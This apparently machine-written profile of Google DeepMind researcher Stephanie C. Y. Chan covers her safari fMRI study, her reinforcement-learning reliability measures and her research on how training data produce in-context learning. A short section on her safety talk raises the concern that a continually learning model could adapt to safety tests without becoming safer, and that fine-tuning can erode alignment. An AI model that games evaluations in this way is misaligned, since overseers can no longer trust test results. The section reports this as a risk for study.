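# Stephanie C. Y. Chan: from computational neuroscience to Google DeepMind

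## Education, career and present role

Stephanie C. Y. Chan is a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. She studies how AI models learn, and above all how language models learn a new task from text or examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In her best-known paper, from 2022, she and her co-authors traced this ability to statistical properties of a model's training data. Chan trained as a neuroscientist and worked at startups before she moved into machine learning research at Google.

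### MIT, Princeton and the startups

Chan studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she took bachelor's degrees in brain and cognitive sciences and in physics. Neurotree, an online database of academic mentors, lists her as a research assistant there to Edward Boyden, who builds tools for studying the brain; Edward Gibson, who works on language; and Ruth Rosenholtz, who works on vision.

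Chan and Boyden developed a device for gene therapy in the brain, which often uses viruses to carry new genes into cells. A single needle reaches only one spot, but a brain circuit spreads through three dimensions, so they built an array of injectors that can deliver viruses to many spots in an intact brain. They described it with a third author in 2010, and the array is patented, according to Chan's biography on The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

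Chan began graduate work in neuroscience at Princeton in 2010. Her supervisors were Yael Niv, who studies how people and animals learn from reward, and Kenneth Norman, who studies memory. In her thesis, finished in 2016, she combined models of behaviour with brain scans to work out which algorithms the brain uses to learn, remember and decide.

Chan then left academia and led small research teams at AI startups in Boston, Barcelona and Hong Kong. According to The Transmitter, her projects after Princeton included software that infers a person's emotions, both for the general population and for people with conditions such as Down syndrome and autism. She had already served on a planning committee of the Massachusetts Down Syndrome Congress for a statewide programme for teenagers and young adults.

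### The Google AI Residency and the reliability paper

Chan joined Google through its AI Residency, a programme that trained people from varied backgrounds in machine learning research. Her earliest paper listed in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, is about reinforcement learning. She wrote it at Google Research, before she joined DeepMind.

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, and training changes them little by little to improve the outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a score, called a reward, for the results. Training then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that sets how the agent acts in each situation.

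Reinforcement learning was notoriously erratic. Two training runs of the same algorithm could end with very different results even if they differed only in their initial random numbers. Comparing average scores hides this variation, which matters to an engineer who needs one working system. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed a set of standard reliability measures in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and released code to compute them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper in 2020.

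They measured variability along three axes:

- Across time, within one training run. Performance may climb smoothly or lurch up and down, and an unstable run forces engineers to stop and test the agent often in order to catch it at its best.
- Across training runs. An algorithm may succeed once and fail the next time, which makes results hard to reproduce.
- Across rollouts of a fixed policy. A rollout is one trial of an agent whose training has ended. Its scores may still differ from trial to trial, because chance plays a part in the environment.

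On each axis, they measured how widely the results spread and how bad the bad outcomes were. For the spread, or dispersion, they used the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If five training runs end with scores of 20, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the 25th percentile is 70 and the 75th is 90, so the interquartile range is 20. The very poor run doesn't affect that figure. This is deliberate, because training scores often fall into two clumps, one near the starting level and one near the final level, and a standard deviation describes such data badly.

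The poor run does count in the measure of risk, which Chan and her co-authors borrowed from finance. Conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

Here X is the score, α is the share of outcomes counted as the worst, and VaR_α(X) is the score at that percentile. With α at 0.25, the cut-off in the example is 70. The scores at or below it are 20 and 70, which average 45. If the worst run had scored 60 instead of 20, the interquartile range would still be 20, but the conditional value at risk would rise to 65.

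Scores within a single run vary even when an agent improves steadily, so Chan and colleagues computed dispersion on the change from one evaluation to the next. An agent that scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 changes by 10 each time, so its dispersion across time is zero. To measure risk across time, they looked at sudden drops between evaluations and at drawdown, the gap between the current score and the best score so far. An agent that scores 80, 75, 70 and 60 never loses more than 10 points in one step but finishes 20 points below its peak.

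They then compared five algorithms on simulated bodies that have to learn movements such as walking and swimming, training each algorithm 30 times on each task. Two algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance during training, at about the same level. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but both were relatively unreliable once training had ended. They also compared four algorithms on 60 Atari video games. Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures.

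The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain. Chan and her co-authors had tuned the algorithms in the movement tasks for final performance, and tuning for steadiness might have produced a different order. The Atari data included only five runs per game, which is few for estimating worst cases. Neither limitation much weakens the general finding, which requires only some clear cases in which median performance and reliability do not match.

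### DeepMind and in-context learning

By 2022 Chan was working at DeepMind, which Google merged with its Brain research team the following year to form Google DeepMind. One of her 2022 papers still concerned reinforcement learning, specifically agents in environments where a few things are common and most are rare. But her main subject became the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into small pieces and processes each one using attention, a mechanism that computes how relevant the earlier pieces are and draws more information from the more relevant ones.

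A transformer can use information in two ways, and much of Chan's research concerns the relation between them. In-weights learning stores information in the weights through gradual training. In-context learning uses information in the current input to handle a new task, without changing the weights. A guest at a games evening might play chess from years of practice, then play a game she has never seen by following the rule sheet. Playing chess is like in-weights learning, and playing the new game is like in-context learning. But the guest will probably remember some of the new rules the next day, whereas a model keeps nothing from its context once the text is gone, unless someone supplies the text again or trains the model on it.

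Chan has done most of this work with a small group of co-authors. Felix Hill was the last-named author of the 2022 paper, a position usually given to the senior researcher, and he also co-wrote the later papers on how in-context learning develops. Hill has died, and Chan dedicated a 2025 paper to him. Andrew Lampinen, another co-author of the 2022 paper, shared first authorship with Chan and Arslan Chaudhry on a 2025 paper comparing learning from context with learning from further training. Aaditya Singh is the first-named author of three papers, from 2023 to 2025, on how in-context learning appears and sometimes fades during training. Andrew Saxe, who works on the theory of learning at University College London, co-wrote all three and shared the senior role with Chan on the last two.

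She has also contributed to much larger projects. Genie (2024), a model that generates environments a user can move around in, has 25 listed authors. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, from the same year, is closer to her specialty. It examines what happens when a prompt contains hundreds or thousands of worked examples instead of a handful. Chan is listed as a contributor rather than a lead on both papers.

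### Statements on AI safety and governance

Chan's fullest public statement on AI safety is a talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). She first gave it as a keynote at CoLLAs, a conference on lifelong learning agents, and gave it again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. Continual learning means that a model keeps updating its knowledge and skills as the world changes. Developers now usually train a model, test it and release it, then keep its weights fixed until the next version. Chan expects advances in continual learning soon and sees good reasons to want them, but she worries that much of current safety practice assumes a model that does not change.

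In the slides for the later version, Chan (2026) discusses two cases, testing before release and alignment. Before release, developers run a new model through benchmarks, let testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and publish the results in a document called a model card. If the model keeps learning, nobody can assume that those results still hold a month later, and the tests cost too much to repeat constantly. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. A major family of alignment methods uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human or AI judgments of the model's answers. This stage of training is too large and expensive to redo after every update. To illustrate the scale, she asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, or that half of the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their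 lives.

Frequent testing could also cause a problem. If a model learns from everything it encounters, it also learns from the tests, and it may adapt to them without becoming safer.

Chan draws her evidence from what she calls weak continual learning, chiefly fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on new data. She cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. This is good evidence that small changes to the weights can undo alignment by accident, but weaker evidence about systems designed from the start to learn continually. Chan acknowledges that the problem might largely disappear if researchers solve continual learning "in the right ways".

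Her suggestions are tentative. Classifiers that monitor a model's behaviour during use would still work, since they do not depend on a test before release. So would checks on relationships that should hold whatever else changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. She thinks these tools are probably not enough. For the longer term, she draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which new experience easily revises the outer beliefs but hardly moves the inner ones, such as the rules of logic. A model built on that pattern might learn new facts freely and keep its core values stable. She asks her audience how to make sure that the core values are the right ones, but does not offer an answer. She returned to the subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026,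 in the second half of a talk titled *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

In a blog post, *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), she addresses a different dispute, over whether language models understand anything. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning. Chan grants that their argument has much validity and that models still lack contact with the world in fundamental ways, but she gives two reasons for revising it. First, much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, a point she takes from a paper by Hill and Steven Piantadosi. The meaning of "postage stamp", for example, depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Second, developers now put a large share of their training effort into reinforcement learning, so models learn from the consequences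 of what they do as well as from predicting text. The second reason is more debatable, because a reward for a correct answer in mathematics is a real consequence but gives a model no contact with physical objects such as postage stamps.

Chan probably co-wrote one paper on governance, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), with Marchal and colleagues. Its second author is listed as Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind, without the middle initials that she normally uses. The paper reports no experiments and makes an ethical and political argument about AI agents that gather, judge and produce knowledge with little human input. Marchal and colleagues hold that such agents should earn trust by showing competence, laying out their reasoning so that others can prove it wrong, and being honest about the limits of what they know. They also want institutions around the agents, including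 verifiable credentials that identify an agent and its owner, and protected collections of knowledge that human experts have checked. They worry, too, that people who leave their thinking to agents will lose the skill. They suggest that an agent that sees a student's notes might ask what the student thinks of the structure before it offers to write the essay.

### Present role

Chan describes her work at Google DeepMind as having two aims. One is a science of AI, which treats modern AI systems as objects of study, and her main topic there is in-context learning in transformers. The other is AI that empowers people. She believes AI can add to human potential, for example through education, provided its makers develop it responsibly and inclusively. The selected research on her website includes two papers under the heading of education, one from 2024 on how to evaluate generative AI for teaching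 and one from 2025 on LearnLM, Google's effort to make its Gemini models better at helping people learn.

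## Doctoral research on how the brain infers a situation

In her doctoral thesis, *What's going on?* (2016), Chan asked how people work out what situation they are in when they can't observe it directly, and how the answer shapes their decisions and memories. Someone who arrives late to a lecture may not know whether it is the department colloquium or an undergraduate class. The age of the audience and the number of people taking notes are evidence, but nothing in the room settles the question. The kind of event is a latent cause, a hidden situation that an observer has to infer from the evidence it produces.

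Reinforcement learning and memory research each had their own words for such situations. In reinforcement learning, a state is the description of the current situation that an agent uses to choose what to do. A useful state leaves out irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the tablecloth when two people are talking in a restaurant, and may include things nobody can see, such as the topics they have already covered. In memory research, a schema is the gist of a kind of situation, together with what a person has learned to expect in it. Context is the information the brain stores alongside a memory, such as time, place and mood, that helps bring the memory back in similar circumstances.

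Chan saw that finding the right state and finding the right schema are much the same problem. Researchers in both fields had also pointed to overlapping parts of the brain: the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), which is at the front of the brain above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. She therefore suspected that the brain uses the same machinery for both.

### The safari experiment

To test this idea, Chan, Niv and Norman (2016), in *A Probability Distribution over Latent Causes, in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, had 32 people go on a virtual safari through a reserve with four sectors and five kinds of animal. Every kind of animal lived in every sector, but in different proportions, so people couldn't tell for certain from one animal photograph which sector it came from.

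Participants first toured the sectors one at a time and learned the proportions from experience. Each sector had its own colour, scenery and music. Over two days they saw 800 animals on these tours, and before each animal appeared they guessed which of two it would be. By the last tours they chose the more likely animal 73% of the time.

Then they lay in a brain scanner and saw between one and six animals from an unnamed sector. They had 2.5 seconds to say which of two sectors was the more likely source or, on half the trials, the less likely one. The researchers picked the two sectors at random, so the most likely of the four was often not an option. Because the question could come after any animal, participants had a reason to update their judgment after each one. Norman expected people to fail if they tried to do the math consciously, according to Princeton University's *The brain performs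 feats of math to make sense of the world*.

Participants were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 69% when the most likely sector was an option and 66% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who remembered only the most likely sector would have had to guess when it was not an option, so participants must have had some sense of how probable the other sectors were.

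### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the animals. Since all four sectors are equally likely at the start, the rule takes a simple form:

P(sector | animals) ∝ P(animal 1 | sector) × P(animal 2 | sector) × …

Each term on the right is a likelihood, the share of a sector's animals that are of that kind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the four results so that they add up to 1. The scaled results are the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the four sectors given the evidence.

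Here is an invented example in which a participant sees one lion and one zebra:

| | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion likelihood | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Zebra likelihood | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Posterior (product ÷ 0.16) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Sum of likelihoods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Lions are twice as common in sector 1 as in sector 2, but zebras are so rare in sector 1 that sector 2 is more likely overall. Adding the likelihoods instead of multiplying them would leave the two sectors tied. Adding is wrong, but people might plausibly do it. Each animal might bring sectors to mind in proportion to how strongly a person associates them with it, and these associations might add up.

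The two methods predict different answers, so Chan and colleagues could compare them with what participants actually chose. People are not perfectly consistent, and the researchers allowed for this with a standard formula:

P(choose sector A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(p_A − p_B)))

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that a method assigns to the two sectors on offer, and β sets how closely choices follow them. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. The average fitted β for the Bayesian method was about 4. At that value, a person who multiplies would pick sector 2 over sector 1 in the invented example about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a person who adds.

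Such differences add up over many trials, and multiplication accounted for the answers better. The researchers also tried several shortcuts, such as treating each animal as a vote for the sector where it is most common, but none fit the answers better than the Bayesian method. All the methods fit better with each participant's own estimates of the animal proportions than with the true ones. So people seem to have combined the evidence roughly correctly, starting from slightly wrong beliefs about the reserve.

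### What activity in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked

The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They focused on the suborbital sulcus, a part of the OFC about 100 voxels in size, because the areas associated with states and schemas overlap there.

Nobody knew what a pattern of activity meaning "probably sector 2" would look like. Representational similarity analysis gets around this problem by comparing patterns with one another:

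1. Record the pattern of activity across the voxels each time an animal appears.
2. Compare every pattern with every other one. This gives a table of how similar the brain activity was at each pair of moments.
3. Make a second table for the same pairs of moments from a signal that the region might carry, for example how similar the posterior was at the two moments.
4. Correlate the two tables by rank. A positive result means that moments with similar posteriors tended to have similar brain activity.

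A positive result for the posterior is not enough on its own. The posterior tends to be similar whenever the same animal is on screen, so a region that registered only the animal would also show some match. The researchers therefore tested 12 candidate signals, including these:

| Candidate signal | Match with OFC activity |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the posterior | 0.0141 |
| Rank order of the four sectors | 0.0122 |
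| Posterior | 0.0122 |
| Most probable sector | 0.0096 |
| Overall uncertainty (entropy) | 0.0089 |
| Animal on screen | 0.0003 |
| Time since the session began | −0.0364 |

All the matches are small, so the case for the logarithm rests on its consistency. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their participants at random, it matched better than each alternative in at least 95% of the samples.

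A logarithmic format would also be convenient for the brain. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a brain that works with logarithms can combine likelihoods by adding instead of multiplying. Neurons can add, but it is less clear how well they multiply.

The team also ran the analysis across the whole brain, and the OFC stood out again, but the logarithm did not clearly outperform the plain posterior, the rank order of the sectors or the entropy. The plain posterior and the rank order both carry information about all four sectors, so the main idea would still hold if either were the true signal. Entropy is a more serious challenge to that idea, because it measures only how unsure a person is. The logarithm outperformed entropy only at a looser statistical threshold, without correction for the many places tested.

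A software bug also gave participants wrong feedback on some of the trials that showed a single animal, and nobody noticed until the data had been collected. Chan and colleagues therefore used participants' own estimates of the proportions for the brain analysis, and fitted a version of the Bayesian method that learns from feedback. The fitted learning rates were low, averaging about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the wrong feedback probably had little effect.

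### Later tests of the finding

An fMRI study can show that activity in a region changes along with a belief, but not that the belief depends on the activity. Testing that dependence requires interfering with the region, which several teams have now done in animals.

Schiereck and colleagues (2025), in *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference*, trained rats to wait for water rewards of 5 to 80 microlitres. The rats went through periods of low, high or mixed rewards, with no signal to mark which period they were in. A reward of 20 microlitres could occur in all three. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed*, that amount is worth a long wait in a low period but is the smallest reward available in a high one. Trained rats waited longer in low periods. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the rats became worse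 at updating their beliefs about which period they were in. In rats that used inference, OFC neurons also changed their firing abruptly after trials that revealed a change of period.

This is stronger evidence than the safari study that inference depends on the OFC. It doesn't settle whether the region represents a probability for every possible situation, or whether it represents those probabilities as logarithms. It is also uncertain whether the rat OFC corresponds to the human OFC, a problem Chan had raised in her thesis.

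Research on mice suggests the same. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, inactivating either the OFC or the anterior cingulate cortex affected performance, but only inactivating the OFC made mice stop inferring the hidden state and react to the stimuli directly. In monkeys, however, silencing the OFC impaired learning from direct experience as well as inference, according to *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, so the region probably does more than infer hidden situations.

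### The other two thesis experiments

*Orbitofrontal cortex and learning predictions of state transitions*, a 2020 preprint by Chan, Schuck, Nina Lopatina, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Niv, reports another experiment, on how people learn which states follow which. Twenty-four hungry volunteers saw pictures that led to M&M sweets. In the important trials the number of sweets was always two but the colour varied, so an outcome could be surprising without being better or worse than expected. Chan predicted that strong activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) after an outcome would make a person expect the same outcome next time, as an error signal should. Instead, strong activity went with a greater tendency to predict the more common colour, whichever colour had just appeared. The OFC seemed to be involved in learning the sequence, but not in the way she had proposed.

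The last experiment tested a claim from theories of memory that the brain stores a memory together with the meaning of whatever came just before it. In an invented example, someone learns "anchor" after looking at several faces, and later learns "ladder" after several more faces. Recalling "anchor" should make "ladder" more likely to come to mind. Chan used brain scans to estimate how much the category of earlier items lingered in people's thoughts as they learned each new item. People were more likely to recall items together if they had learned them with similar lingering thoughts. The study appeared in 2017 as *Lingering representations of stimuli influence recall organization*. In the thesis, Chan suggests that the meaning of recent experience serves as a rough stand-in for the current situation.

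### A later criticism of the method

Years later, Chan helped show that representational similarity analysis can mislead. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small neural networks to report two features of a row of 32 inputs, each a one or a zero. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. The networks learned to report both perfectly. Unlike with a brain, the researchers knew exactly what they had trained the networks to compute.

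In *Representation biases* (2025), a commentary for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan, Yuxuan Li and Katherine Hermann report that the easy feature explained over half of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. One reason is that networks learn easy features first. Another is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature, so two networks may compute it with patterns that don't match.

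Similarity analysis mostly reflects whatever varies most. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interfering with the network does not fully solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to interfere with using the same kinds of analysis. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which representations account for each part of it.

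For the safari study, the criticism applies most to the low scores. The match for the animal on screen was close to zero, but the OFC might still represent the animal weakly, in a way that affects behaviour but barely changes the similarity table. The top score also doesn't show that the OFC's main role is to track the posterior. The logarithm's narrow lead over the plain posterior looks less secure too, since it could partly reflect which aspects of the posterior the OFC represents most strongly.

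The positive match still holds despite the criticism. The networks' strongly represented features were part of the computation, and changing them changed the output. The evidence that participants tracked all four sectors came from their answers and does not depend on similarity analysis. It is also unknown whether brains have the same bias. They probably learn by different rules from artificial networks and have to save energy, and Lampinen and colleagues note that either difference could shift which features the brain represents most strongly.

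## How training data give rise to in-context learning

Before OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could build neural networks that learned from their context, but only by training them specifically to do so. They typically gave the images new labels in every training sequence, so a network had to learn the labels from the sequence instead of memorizing them. Two of Chan's later co-authors, Adam Santoro and Jane Wang, published first-author papers in this line of work in 2016. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

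Researchers noticed in-context learning as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, which read input one piece at a time and keep a running summary, so the new design was an obvious explanation. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the training data mattered too. In ordinary supervised training, the same items recur with the same labels, so a network can store the labels in its weights. Text lies between this and the purpose-built training. Common words recur constantly with roughly the same meaning, but an unusual surname may appear ten times in one article and hardly ever elsewhere. A model that reads the article has little stored knowledge of the name but plenty of information about it in the context.

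### A task with two solutions

Text mixes many properties together, so Chan and colleagues used images, which let them vary one property at a time. The images came from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The researchers treated each character as a class and gave it a number as its label, which stayed the same throughout training. A training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by its label, and a final image, called the query, whose label the model had to predict. The model was a transformer with about 830,000 parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

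In most of the experiments, 90% of the training sequences were bursty. Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear in clusters instead of evenly over time. Here it meant that the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples. Chan and colleagues show such a sequence in their slides, with letters added here for the characters:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
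| Character | A | A | C | B | D | A | B | B | A |
| Label | 821 | 821 | 45 | 216 | 579 | 821 | 216 | 216 | ? |

The answer is 821, and a model can reach it in two ways. It can find the earlier As in the sequence and copy their label, or it can learn from previous sequences that A is always 821. Character B also appears three times, so the model can't succeed just by giving the most frequent label. The other 10% of sequences contained characters drawn at random, so the context rarely helped.

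Accuracy in training can't show which method a model uses, because both give the same answer. Chan and colleagues therefore tested each kind of learning separately:

- **In-context learning.** The model saw four examples each of two characters that were absent from its training. The researchers randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1, so memory was no help. They compared only the model's scores for those two labels, which makes chance 1/2.
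- **In-weights learning.** The model saw eight different characters from its training, with their usual labels, and then a query character that was not among them. The context was no help, and chance was about 1/1600.

The model had already seen the labels 0 and 1 in training, where each belonged to some character. The in-context test therefore shows that a model can attach a familiar label to an unfamiliar character, but not that it can handle a label it has never seen. Chan and colleagues note that familiar labels should, if anything, make the test harder, because the model has to override what it has learned about them.

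### Four changes to the training data

| Change | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Better | Worse |
| More classes (100 to 12,800) | Better | Worse |
| Several labels per class | Better | Not reported |
| More variation within a class | Better | Worse |

With more classes, a model sees each one less often and has fewer chances to memorize it. But even after the same number of exposures to each class, a model with 1,600 classes was much slower to memorize them, so fewer exposures are not the whole reason. To reach 12,800 classes, the researchers rotated and mirrored the characters. Some characters look the same afterwards, so one image could have several labels, which may explain part of the improvement at that size. Neither a large number of classes nor burstiness was enough on its own.

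For the third change, the researchers gave each character several possible labels but used only one of them within any sequence, just as a word with several meanings usually keeps one meaning within a document. The model could memorize a character's possible labels, but it needed the context to determine which one applied.

Chan and her colleagues were surprised to find that making the characters harder to recognize strengthened in-context learning, because it hampered memorization more. The versions ranged from the easiest, in which each class was a single image that never changed, to the hardest, in which each class included all 20 people's drawings.

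Chan's models did almost as well on new characters as on characters from their training, so they were not just drawing on similar training examples. Some researchers at the time suspected that language models did only that and did not really learn from their prompts.

### Why a skewed distribution allows both

None of these models was good at both kinds of learning, although large language models are. Up to this point every class had been equally common. Chan and colleagues next made some classes much more common than others, using a Zipfian distribution:

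p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

Here x is a class's rank, with 1 for the most common class, and α controls how skewed the distribution is. If α is 0, all classes are equally common. If α is 1, the second class is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern, with α close to 1.

With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the terms 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to about 10.03, so the most common class makes up 1/10.03 of the data, or about 10%. The first ten terms add up to 2.93, so the ten most common classes make up about 29%. With no skew, any ten classes would make up 0.08%. The 85 or so most common classes make up half of the skewed data, with the rest spread across more than 12,700 others.

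Chan and colleagues found that a model trained on such data sees the most common classes often enough to memorize them, but still needs the context for the rest. With no skew, models learned in context but not in weights. As α rose, in-context learning got worse, while memory for the ten most common classes improved. At α = 1, models did well on both. Models didn't memorize the rare classes at any α. At α = 3, three classes made up 97% of the data, and even in-weights learning got worse.

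Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much simpler two-layer network trained on artificial data. He suggests that whichever of the two kinds of learning succeeds first leaves few errors to drive the other. With α = 1, the network soon memorizes the common classes, but the rare ones keep causing errors until it learns to use the context. Then almost no errors remain and memorization stops, which would explain why the network never stores the rare classes in its weights. Reddy's network always ended up relying on memory if any of the training sequences were not bursty, whereas Chan's 2022 models learned in context when 10% were not bursty.

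Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, turned the competition into a theory. (Bryan Chan is a different researcher, though the paper thanks Stephanie Chan for comments.) Their simplified model has one part that memorizes, one part that copies labels from the context, and a gate that learns which part to trust for each input. For the memorizing part, the main term in the expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is

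(C − 1)/2 × ln(N)/N

where C is the number of labels and N is the number of times the model has been trained on that input. With ten labels, this gives 1.04 after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The copying part doesn't improve in this way, because irrelevant examples in the context always blur its answer. If three of eight examples are relevant, as in a bursty sequence, the settings that Bryan Chan and colleagues use for illustration put its loss at 0.19 or more. The gate should therefore choose the context after 10 examples and memory after 1,000.

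On this view, whether a model uses the context depends on how well it can learn the answer in its weights. Frequency affects this, but so does noise. When Bryan Chan and colleagues made their inputs noisy enough, memory stayed unreliable and the model kept using the context, however much data it had. The same reasoning explains the surprising result about varied handwriting.

The exact value of α = 1 deserves less weight. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup. They also found that models trained at α = 1 often gave a label that was not in the context when they could answer with any label, although the models still beat chance. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained small transformers on a related task in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. At α = 1, only about half learned it, and the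 rest stayed at chance.

Skewed data can also hinder learning. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chan, Lampinen and two colleagues built simulated worlds with this kind of skew, including a maze and a grid. They tested agents on common and rare things equally, or only on the rare ones. Developers usually avoid the problem by making their training data more even, but the in-context learning results suggest that the skew may be useful.

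### From handwritten characters to language models

These results explain in-context learning in language models only if natural language has the same properties as the artificial data and language models respond to those properties as the small image models did.

Linguists have documented these properties in language for decades: skewed word frequencies, clustering of words and words with multiple meanings. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example of clustering, since it appears several times in that paper and not at all in most documents. But the 2022 experiments used stronger clustering than ordinary text usually has. In nine out of ten sequences, three of the eight examples came from the class the model had to predict.

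The second premise was weaker in 2022. Chan's models predicted one label at the end of each sequence, whereas language models are trained to predict every next word. Chan and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for that kind of training.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested a similar idea on real text. They trained small language models on a billion tokens, or word pieces, of English web text and looked for induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. They varied how many passages contained repeated word pairs while keeping passage length fixed. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of the passages had repeated pairs. In further experiments with artificial text, the most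 important factors were how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first word predicted the second. A skewed distribution of word frequencies mattered only in borderline cases.

This is the best support for applying the 2022 result to language, though it also narrows that result. Repeated pairs are a specific form of burstiness, so the finding about burstiness carries over well, but the Zipfian distribution seems less important for getting in-context learning started. However, induction heads are only a proxy for in-context learning, and Aoyama and colleagues mention research that attributes learning from worked examples in a prompt to a different kind of head.

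They also found that repetition changed how strong the heads became but not when they appeared. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), by contrast, repetition within the context made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner on an artificial task. Repeating material across training examples made it appear up to twice as soon, but with some risk of overfitting. The effect on timing may therefore depend on the task.

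Bryan Chan and colleagues looked for the competition between memory and context in a full language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it a little further on eight questions about where people live, teaching it, for example, that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they asked where the person lived after stating a different city in the prompt, such as the invented Kjheergg. The original model always answered Kjheergg, but the retrained one sometimes gave the memorized city. This shows that new memories can displace in-context learning in a real language model, but not how the model acquired in-context learning.

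Azizian and Hasan (2025) also make a theoretical case that a long tail has drawbacks. Their paper, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treats in-context learning as working out which task the prompt comes from. After T examples, the main term in their bound on the error is proportional to log(1/π)/T, where π is the task's probability in training. By this measure, a task with a probability of one in a million needs about twice as many examples as one with a probability of one in a thousand. A heavy-tailed distribution makes unusual tasks more probable, so a model can identify them from fewer examples. But learning such a distribution well takes more training tasks. In experiments on linear regression, models trained on heavy-tailed data did better on unusual tasks, but the advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks.

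Azizian and Hasan say this trade-off explains the 2022 results, which they describe as showing that heavier tails help up to a point. The explanation fits those results only loosely. In a Zipfian distribution, a larger α means a thinner tail of rare classes, and Chan and colleagues found the best in-context learning with no skew. α = 1 worked best for getting both in-context and in-weights learning in one model.

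### Whether attention is necessary

Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, a basic one and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control what it keeps. They used the same training data and matched the networks for depth, layer size and approximate number of parameters. They trained each of the three designs with 2 and with 12 layers, running each version 15 times with different learning rates. No recurrent network ever did better than chance at in-context learning. The transformers were also as good or slightly better at in-weights learning, so the recurrent networks' failure can't be explained simply by a bias toward memorization. They concluded that the right data and the right architecture are both necessary for in-context learning.

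Later work has overturned the stronger reading of that result. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained 13 architectures on the bursty Omniglot task, in 1,512 runs. In the best runs, 12 of the 13 learned in context, including all three recurrent networks. One of these, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), did so even when only half the sequences were bursty. On average, though, the recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed their successes to lucky settings. Several newer designs without standard attention, such as Mamba, learned in context consistently when 90% of the sequences were bursty.

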